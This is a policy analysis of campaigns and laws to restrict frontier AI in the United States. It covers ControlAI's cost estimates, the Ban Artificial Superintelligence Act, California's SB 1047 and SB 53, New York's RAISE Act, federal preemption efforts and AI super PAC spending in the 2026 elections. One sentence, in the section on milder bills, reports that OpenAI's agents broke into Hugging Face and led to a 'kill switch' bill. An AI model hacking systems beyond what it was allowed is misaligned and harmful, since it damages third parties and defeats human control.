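A lawmaker's support is also several steps from a result. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 cases in which people made demands of those who build or use AI. It found that success was often "partial, reversible, or limited in scope", and it advises campaigners to treat putting a promise into practice as a separate fight. The study chose well-documented cases, so it cannot show how often campaigns succeed, but it suggests that one of the main factors that help is harm that people can see and trace to someone. This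 puts campaigns about extinction at a disadvantage, since extinction would have no victims until it was too late to act.

### Testing the 10 percent estimate

ControlAI estimates that $50 million a year would give it about a 10 percent chance of achieving an international ban within a few years, and that about $500 million a year would raise this to 30 percent. It says these figures come mostly from gut feeling, but it lists the main obstacles it considered, and readers can check whether the numbers are consistent with each other.

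The organization would have to keep a good internal culture while growing very fast, show that its methods work at this scale, and keep raising money. Its cost assumptions, such as the price of reaching people through advertising, would have to hold. AI would have to become one of the ten most prominent issues in the United States and in two or three other major countries, and governments would have to act on a correct understanding of the danger. The major powers would have to join the ban, or the countries behind it would have to be strong enough to deter the rest.

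For all six conditions to have a 10 percent chance of happening, each needs about a 68 percent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened. For a 30 percent chance, each needs about 82 percent. Those are high odds for the last three. If the three conditions about ControlAI itself have an 80 percent chance each, and the three about voters and governments have 30 percent each, the chance of all six is 1.4 percent.

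Some of the practical assumptions also look optimistic. With $50 million, ControlAI would hire about 18 people to brief Congress, and it believes they could meet all 535 members in three to six months. Its first staff member met 3.6 members a month. At that pace, 18 people would need a little over eight months, and the first 18 members met were probably among the easiest to reach. On the other hand, organizations get meetings more easily once they are well known.

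The group cautiously estimates that its advertising could show its message to every American adult about three times, but it thinks people need to see a message at least 7 to 10 times to remember it. It could instead reach a tenth of adults about 30 times each. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and a few percent of answers is often enough to put an issue in the top ten. To reach that share, the advertisements would have to persuade perhaps a third of the people who saw them to put AI ahead of prices, immigration and health care.

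ControlAI also hopes to increase its mailing list from 180,000 people to 2 million. About 2 percent of subscribers now act on an appeal to contact their lawmakers. At that rate, one appeal to the larger list would produce 40,000 messages, or about 92 for each member of the House. An office would notice that many messages about one subject, especially if ControlAI concentrated the campaign in a few states.

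By ControlAI's own figures, each percentage point of added chance of success costs $5 million for the first $50 million spent and $22.5 million for the next $450 million. A donor who thinks the true chance is 1 percent but believes extinction is likely could still consider the first $50 million well spent. That reasoning works only if the campaign cannot do much harm.

### The danger of warning powerful people

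Critics of ControlAI think it could do great harm. If ministers and generals come to believe in superintelligence, the critics say, they will see it as a weapon and try to get it first. People who understood the danger have responded before by building the technology. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 because he feared what others would do with advanced AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. One writer who shares the critics' view argues that a movement can only work from below, with enough public support to overrule people at the top, and quotes Bill Hibbard's 2003 argument for a public movement.

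ControlAI answers that people usually keep doing what they already do. Altman, an entrepreneur, started a company, and Amodei, an AI researcher, kept doing AI research. Governments make decisions through many people, which should favor caution if enough of them are informed. ControlAI also says its message differs from a warning about a weapon, because a country that builds a superintelligence loses control of it and so gains no power over its enemies.

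The critics have a good reply to the first point, because if people keep doing what they already do, politicians will keep seeking power. They can also point to Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to Franklin Roosevelt, which warned that Germany might build an atomic bomb and helped to start the American program. ControlAI's argument about control is stronger, but it works only if a lawmaker remembers all of it. A lawmaker who leaves a briefing believing only that superintelligence would be extremely powerful may be more dangerous than before. Trump has heard of superintelligence, and Representative Greg Casar said in a press release, reposted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, that Trump "says he wants to encourage it".

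ControlAI is also confident because almost nobody wants to die, so it expects less opposition than other campaigns face. It compares its budget with the roughly $400 million that both sides spent on abortion measures in 2024. But an AI company can oppose a ban without defending extinction. It can argue that the risk is tiny, that its own safety work is good, or that China will build the system anyway. Each argument gives a worried lawmaker a respectable reason to vote no.

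### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, announced a bill on September 3, 2026 that would enact in the United States much of what the 2025 signers had asked for. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 5493 on September 23, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day. Some employees of the companies the bill would restrict supported it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

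The bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. The pause covers advanced AI systems. The House version generally defines these as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Ten thousand modern chips can perform that many in about a month. GPT-4's training used about twice that many, by outside estimates, so the pause would also stop companies that are years behind the leaders.

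During the pause, no one could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already public. People could keep using the models they have. The rule, as The Standard describes it, might prevent a company from retraining a released model to fix a safety flaw.

The pause would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. The bill sets no end date. US officials paused gain-of-function research in 2014 until they had a new policy, which took more than three years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. The president could prolong the AI pause by leaving posts empty or, as Trump would almost certainly prefer, end it early by appointing people who would write permissive rules.

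After the pause, developers would need the department's permission to work on the most advanced systems and its approval to deploy them. The secretary would adjust the compute threshold every year, which could help the law keep up with better algorithms. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the department could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it.

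The permanent ban depends on the definition of superintelligence, which the sponsors changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as Sanders and Casar proposed it on September 3, would have banned any system that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might have argued that several models on sale that day already qualified. By September 23, the definition required a system to exceed human abilities across most domains. Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity, even if it is worse than people at most things.

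The later wording is narrower but still hard to apply. Someone would have to decide what counts as a domain and which humans the machine has to beat. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt's complaint that no clear line divides AGI from narrower AI applies equally to the line between AGI and superintelligence. Courts do deal with vague terms, however, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 still works partly because Parliament wrote it broadly. A ban can also discourage people whom no inspector would catch, because most researchers want to publish their work and would rather not spend their careers on something their country has made a crime.

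A person who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Tom's Guide says this applies to some company decision-makers and to individuals acting on their own. Others could be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies could lose the assets and intellectual property involved. They could also face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action to dissolve the company permanently. Penalties this severe could deter even a company with more than $100 billion in the bank. They could also make juries and judges reluctant to convict, particularly when the defendant says he was building a tool for scientists.

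None of this binds developers abroad. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, but the pause at home would start without waiting for other countries. Opponents of the bill therefore say it would give China the lead.

### Prospects in Congress

Republican leaders have no plans to pass the bill, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and an original sponsor, wants her party to make a pause and a ban its first priority in the next Congress.

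Even with the large majorities that Democrats won in November, a ban on superintelligence would be hard to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so if all 56 members of the new majority supported the ban, they would still need four Republicans. Trump could then veto it, and he probably would, since his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans, even if every Democrat voted in favor. Many Democrats do not support the ban, and an Associated Press report carried by WPXI found no clear agreement in Congress on the main points of an AI law, including whether it should override state laws.

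The earlier method of estimating net delay also applies here. Suppose the bill has a 2 percent chance of becoming law in the next two years, the pause would last 24 months, and half of the work would continue abroad. The expected net delay is then 0.02 × 24 × 0.5 = 0.24 months, or about a week. These inputs are guesses, and the 2 percent figure would change a great deal if Trump changed his mind or an AI system caused a disaster.

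Milder bills have better chances because members of both parties support them. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require government testing of the most powerful models. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarizes the bill's penalties. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the government order a shutdown, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

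| Bill | What the government could do | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause training above 10^25 operations, license later work, ban superintelligence | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Test models trained with more than 10^26 operations | At least $1 million a day |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a company to shut down or slow a dangerous model | Up to $20 million per violation |

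The fines in the two milder bills are small for the largest developers. Anthropic took in about $122 million a day in the first nine months of 2026, or $20 million roughly every four hours. But a shutdown order could cost it the income from a whole model, and a company that openly defied such an order would have trouble with its customers and insurers. The Kill Switch Act would let officials stop a system after it became dangerous, while Sanders and Casar want to prevent anyone from building such a system.

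Nat Purser, who works on US policy for a group that supports mandatory audits of frontier developers, told the Associated Press that she sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. The deal she has in mind would probably include audits and incident reports rather than a pause. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked in September for their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills.

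### Support and priority

Campaigners often say that the public is already on their side, and polls mostly support this. An AP-NORC poll in September 2026 found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". In a poll published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, 64 percent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed.

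A person can think that AI is moving too fast and still oppose a pause, a new federal department or prison for engineers. Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023 Jamie Elsey and David Moss of the research group Rethink Priorities found that 51 percent of Americans would support a pause on some AI research and 25 percent would oppose it. A few weeks earlier, YouGov had asked about the 2023 letter in several ways and found support closer to 60 percent.

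To gauge how much people cared, Elsey and Moss also asked which of several dangers was most likely to cause human extinction. Only 4 percent chose AI, while 42 percent chose nuclear war. The AI figure is probably higher now, because the survey is more than three years old and people have since read about AI agents attacking real companies. But it shows how half the country can support a policy that hardly anyone considers urgent. Legislators know this, and they worry less about what voters tell a pollster than about what changes how they vote, which exit polls measure better.

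### What messages and protests do

In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States to test whether warnings about extinction change minds. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, some about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and some about benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms.

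This finding helps ControlAI, because opponents often complain that talk of extinction distracts from real victims. It is weaker evidence that a campaign can win votes, because people answered soon after reading the headlines, nobody was paying for opposing headlines, and reporting more worry in a survey is very different from calling a senator.

Most of the evidence on protests comes from other causes. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people who read about extreme actions, such as blocking highways or damaging property, became less sympathetic to the protesters. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) then found that a radical group can make a more moderate group in the same movement look better by comparison. That effect came from radical tactics, not radical demands, so a senator who files a bill for a ban in the normal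 way may not make the milder Kill Switch Act look better.

Large peaceful protests seem to help. Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) compared places where it rained on the day of the first big Tea Party rallies in April 2009 with places where it stayed dry. Rain kept people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics, so the comparison is close to a controlled experiment. Where it stayed dry, the movement grew stronger, more people voted Republican in 2010, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. However, the Tea Party could work through a major party, which AI campaigners cannot yet do.

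### Irreplaceable and the nuclear freeze

Irreplaceable, an advocacy group that began in August 2026, is trying to build a mass movement of this kind. In December it launched a campaign costing at least $1 million to demand a halt to all frontier AI development. Its organizers took the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s as their model. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the group, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws.

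Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst and doctoral student at MIT, started the nuclear freeze movement in 1980 with a four-page proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The Nation's *Freeze AI!* describes how she chose a demand that people could understand without studying missiles, and applied it to both countries because she thought most of the public disliked one-sided measures. Activists first put it to voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts, where it won 59 percent in places that also voted for Ronald Reagan. Later ballot measures reached about a third of the American electorate and passed almost everywhere. In June 1982, an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York.

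The nuclear freeze movement never achieved a freeze. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982. In May 1983 it passed a nonbinding one by 278 to 149, but later that month it approved money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate voted the resolution down. In 1984 most Americans told pollsters they supported a freeze. Walter Mondale, the Democratic presidential candidate, also supported it, and he lost 49 states to Reagan. The world's stock of nuclear weapons kept growing until 1986.

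The freeze movement's indirect effects may have been considerable. Congress bought only 50 MX missiles, a quarter of the number Jimmy Carter had planned. Reagan softened his language about nuclear war, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their medium-range land-based missiles. Some historians give the movement much of the credit, while others give it to Gorbachev or to Reagan's hatred of nuclear weapons. A less welcome effect was Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, which survived the scientists' boycott. It was partly an answer to the freeze, since he could offer it as another way to end the nuclear threat.

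Irreplaceable has borrowed the name and scale of the nuclear freeze campaign more than its design. Forsberg made one demand, while Irreplaceable makes three, which it calls a say, a stake and a slowdown. It recruits people who are angry about electric bills, layoffs and what AI is doing to children. This approach could attract far more members than talk of extinction, but ControlAI would expect it to produce weak laws, because a politician could lower electric bills, claim success and leave frontier development alone. The freeze organizers also recruited varied groups, including bishops, unions and retired admirals, but united them behind a single demand.

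Forsberg's proposal was also bilateral, unlike a halt that Congress imposed only on American companies, so her supporters could tell worried voters that the Soviets would have to stop too. Her freeze was also easier to verify, because American satellites could count Soviet missile silos but cannot show what is being trained in a data center.

The group's finances have drawn criticism. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that the group offered organizers $2,000 a week to coordinate student walkouts at more than 100 colleges, names no donors on its public pages, and employs a strategist who also works for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk. A skeptic quoted in the article called the campaign astroturfing, or paying for the appearance of a popular movement. Most large movements pay some of their organizers, so the salaries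 are weak evidence of astroturfing. The failure to name donors is a better reason for criticism, especially since the group attacks the influence of rich technology executives.

Time may be a bigger problem than money. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* calls for building a base in 2026, forming a coalition in 2027, pressing candidates in 2028 and winning a federal law in 2029, with binding rules in place by January 1, 2030. That would be faster than the nuclear freeze campaign, whose supporters waited more than seven years for the 1987 treaty. But if algorithms keep improving threefold each year, by 2030 developers will need only about a twenty-seventh of the compute to match the models of late 2026.

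## State AI laws and the money spent for and against them

*Irreplaceable* expresses hope for a federal law in 2029, but California and New York already have laws regulating frontier AI developers. The sponsors had to overcome resistance from technology companies, investors and cautious governors, and the final laws require much less than the bills they replaced.

### California's two attempts

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The bill required developers to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely before they began training it. They also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical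 harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

Wiener had already softened the bill by then. An earlier version would have created a state agency for frontier models and given the attorney general broad power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic asked him to remove both, and in August he dropped the agency and narrowed the power to sue. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

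Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The companies had asked for the veto, but his objection, taken literally, was a reason to regulate more companies. He asked a group of experts for advice, and their 2025 report emphasized transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that approach, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

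SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It has no shutdown requirement or ban on risky releases, and shortly before the final vote legislators removed a provision that would have required outside audits from 2030. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or European agreements.

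The penalties shrank too. Under SB 1047, the fine for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum fines would be $100 million and $300 million. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million per violation, whatever the model cost.

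SB 53 is still more useful than its fines suggest. If a developer promises in its published plan to stop work at some level of danger, breaking that promise is now illegal. The developer can rewrite the plan, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Large developers must also summarize for the state the risks they see in using their own models internally. The state does not publish these summaries, but they give officials some information about unreleased models, which outside trackers cannot see.

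### New York's law before and after signature

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Two Democrats, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored the bill. It barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Governors of New York often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterward. This gives lobbyists another chance to change the bill after both chambers have voted. Technology companies and investors pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to change the RAISE Act, and she proposed replacing most of it with California's wording. Bores and Gounardes kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. They lost the ban on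 risky deployments and accepted a 90% cut in the maximum fines. Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as signed and amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main size test, besides 10^26 operations | $100 million in computing cost | $500 million in annual revenue | $100 million in computing cost | $500 million in annual revenue |
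| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10%, then 30%, of computing cost | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

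Illinois' SB 315 follows the same general model and adds independent audits. An auditor can find that a company has ignored its own safety plan but cannot halt the company's work.

None of these measures lets an official refuse permission for a training run. SB 1047 came closest, because it would have required developers to have a safety plan and a means of shutdown before they started training, and would have let the attorney general seek a court order. The current laws mostly help people notice that a project is dangerous, which is the first step in a campaign to stop it.

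### Pressure on other states

In 2024, Meta reported spending $24.4 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI about $1.8 million. Neither figure includes state lobbying. Money is only one means of influence, and in Utah a letter may have been enough to influence the outcome.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and a former Google sales manager, proposed HB 286 in 2026. The bill used the same two thresholds as SB 53 and required safety plans, incident reports within 15 days, and plans to protect children who use chatbots. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Fiefia withdrew it but plans to bring it back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States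 Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

Industry lobbying against state AI bills sometimes fails. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, testified against a broad AI bill in Connecticut and then asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Fighting that many bills one at a time is slow, and a single federal law could make it unnecessary.

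### The attempts at preemption

Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject at all, which is called preemption, and much of the industry wants it to do this for frontier AI. The two best-known developers are divided. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), OpenAI thinks only the federal government should regulate AI, while Anthropic supports the laws in California and New York.

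Congressional Republicans tried to preempt state AI laws in 2025 by adding a ten-year moratorium on them to a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. This moratorium would have halted state regulation of AI, whereas people who want to pause AI use the word to mean a halt to AI development.

President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement in which it argues that existing federal rules already override some state AI laws.

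Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to cancel state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the administration's measures is a statute. Butler is probably right that an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but it can still make the law expensive to keep. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before any court had ruled, and EPIC says the new version lacks many important testing requirements. Governor Jared Polis had doubted the original act since signing it, so the lawsuits may only have strengthened his case for changing it.

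In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia, who later called three years "a lifetime in AI," signed a letter against a freeze of that length with 202 other state lawmakers.

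The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, is narrower. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and would stop states from adding duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children and regulate the businesses that use AI, but most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require falls within those three areas.

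On November 19, after the election, Trahan proposed to turn the bill's ceiling on state rules into a floor. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could not keep its 72-hour deadline under a ceiling. It could under a floor, because its rule is stricter, but a state that allowed 30 days would have to accept 15. Someone will have to decide harder cases, such as whether a state with a shorter deadline and smaller fines is "more protective".

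As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law that generally preempts state AI laws. Lau and colleagues note that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to help build new models. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump could veto any bill they pass.

Matt Schruers, who runs the CCIA, says he cares more about a consistent national standard than about preemption itself. He argues that conflicting state rules are hardest on small companies, some of which may leave states where compliance is too difficult. That is a reasonable objection to hundreds of different AI laws, but a weak one to these frontier laws, which place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. His group's estimate that preemption would save the federal government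 about $600 billion by 2035 is even weaker, because about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.

### Two networks of super PACs

The dispute over state laws also drew money into the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began in August 2025, wants light regulation and one national set of rules. Its main donors are OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, which holds a large stake in OpenAI. Public First, a network that began a few months later, wants stricter rules. Its leaders, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, are former members of Congress from opposite parties. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

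Leading the Future copied a method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favor rules the industry opposes, and giving money to allies in both parties. Publicly punishing a few candidates is meant to make many other politicians cautious.

Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had $125 million from donors and that Public First Action, the nonprofit side of the rival network, had raised $80 million. Half of that $80 million came from Anthropic, which Sledge says gave the money on condition that the nonprofit not use it on elections. The restriction may have less effect than it seems to, because using Anthropic's money for other work frees up other donors' money for campaigns.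 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

Estimates of what the networks spent vary widely, mainly because they cover different things.

| Source | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit | At least $54 million | Leading the Future, in the midterms |
| NDTV Profit | More than $63 million | Public First, by its own numbers |
| Stan | $79 million | All AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate seats |
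| Sledge | $50.7 million | Both networks, in primaries, from federal filings |
| White | $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together |

The first two add up to $117 million, which is $38 million more than the total that *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) took from a public tracker of campaign spending. State races may explain part of the difference, because the tracker's total covers only congressional races. Leading the Future, for example, spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. A group's own total may also include staff, polls and general advertising. All of these sums are much smaller than the $445 million that NDTV Profit says Musk put into the election.

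The advertisements often weren't about AI. One ad praised a Democratic representative in Oregon for standing up to drug companies, and another quoted Trump's praise of a Republican in Utah. The winners know who paid for the ads, but they can't easily claim that voters backed their positions on AI regulation.

### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's co-author, ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026, and Leading the Future made him its first major target. The other leading Democrat, Assembly member Micah Lasher, had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. Lasher won on June 23 with 39 percent of the vote. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) put his lead over Bores at roughly four points that night.

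Everyone agrees that Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. The amount spent to help him is less certain.

| Source | Spent for Bores | Groups included |
|---|---|---|
| West Side Spirit | About $11 million | Public First Action |
| NDTV Profit | $15 million | Public First |
| Fortune | $19 million | All super PACs that favor AI safety |

Using federal filings, Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on both sides of the fight at $21.3 million, about 42 percent of everything they spent in primaries. The lowest figure in the table comes from *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*, a report on the result by the neighborhood paper West Side Spirit.

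Bores, who had regulated AI companies, lost even though the AI money behind him exceeded the AI money against him by more than two to one, by Fortune's (2026) count. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million for Lasher, Bores's main rival. Together with Leading the Future's $8 million, that brought outside spending to stop Bores or elect Lasher to about $18 million, compared with $19 million to help Bores. With the money nearly even, Lasher's political connections may have decided the race. The attacks on Bores may also have decided it, since he would have won if just over 2% of voters had switched to him from Lasher.

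The winner, Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. He said on election night that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you", meaning the two AI companies. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that the result did not prove the power of AI money or mean that candidates would avoid the subject.

Leading the Future may have lost more than it gained from the victory. Its attacks made a state legislator nationally known, and WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* says the attacks prompted the spending by groups linked to Anthropic. After the race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would give no more. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that AI money in politics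 was clearly not working.

### The November results

Leading the Future supported 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 (85 percent) won, according to a count NDTV Profit published while two races were undecided. Public First supported 17, and 10 (59 percent) won. These success rates are weak evidence of how many results the money changed.

A group can raise its success rate by giving small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. This makes the group look more powerful than it is, though the donations can still be reasonable, because a safe incumbent votes on bills for years and may remember who helped. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates safe races from competitive ones for Fairshake, whose spokesman had claimed a success rate of about 92 percent. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, and 10 of the 18 that were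 in doubt. In those 18, it spent about half its money on losing candidates.

Most of Leading the Future's spending for the general election, about $10 million, also went to safe seats. Just before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The table lists some of the contested seats where the two networks spent money, in the primary or in November.

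| Seat | Spending | November result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and an allied group, $4.8 million for Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future, about $590,000 for Republican Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Republican Laurie Buckhout in her primary | Buckhout lost |
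| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future, over $300,000 for Democrat Jared Moskowitz in the primaries | Moskowitz won |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Republican Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Republican Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

Leading the Future got the result it wanted in one of these four seats, and Public First did in one of two. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) covers a wider set of competitive races and reports that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency money lost nine of the first twelve called. That count combines two industries and several AI groups that disagree with each other, so it can't show which position on AI did better.

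The candidates' party explains these results better than their views on AI. Democrats won seats all over the country, including Graham's, in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier. Fortune found that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Carson called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but the Republican Public First backed in Alabama also lost.

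Two of Public First's successful candidates may influence federal AI legislation. Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in California. Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law as a state legislator, beat Evans. More than two dozen House members from both parties have already formed a caucus on AI safety.

### What voters said

Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would harm society more than it helped. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that in the same poll, 23 percent called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Seventy-six percent would oppose a new one in their community. Voters also rejected data centers in local ballot measures.

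These figures are much higher than those in earlier polls on how urgent people thought AI was, but a voter can call several issues major. The CNN exit poll asked for a single top concern. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) gives its early results as 39 percent for the economy, 32 for democracy, 14 for immigration, 8 for health care, 4 for foreign policy and 3 for crime. These add up to 100, so voters probably chose from a list that didn't include AI. The poll can't show how AI would have ranked, although CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says data centers were not the most crucial issue.

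CBS found that most Republicans opposed a data center near them but still voted mainly for Republicans, so the issue was not strong enough to change which party most of them chose. The questions were also about buildings, with their noise and electricity use, not about superintelligence. A legislator could reasonably conclude that voters want protection from data centers but still not know whether they would support a limit on training compute.

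### Deterrence and publicity

Leading the Future's money would have its greatest effect on politicians the group never targeted. If a state senator decides not to write a bill because of what happened to Bores, that decision won't appear in any campaign filing. The results therefore can't rule out deterrence, but they give nervous legislators several reasons to be less worried.

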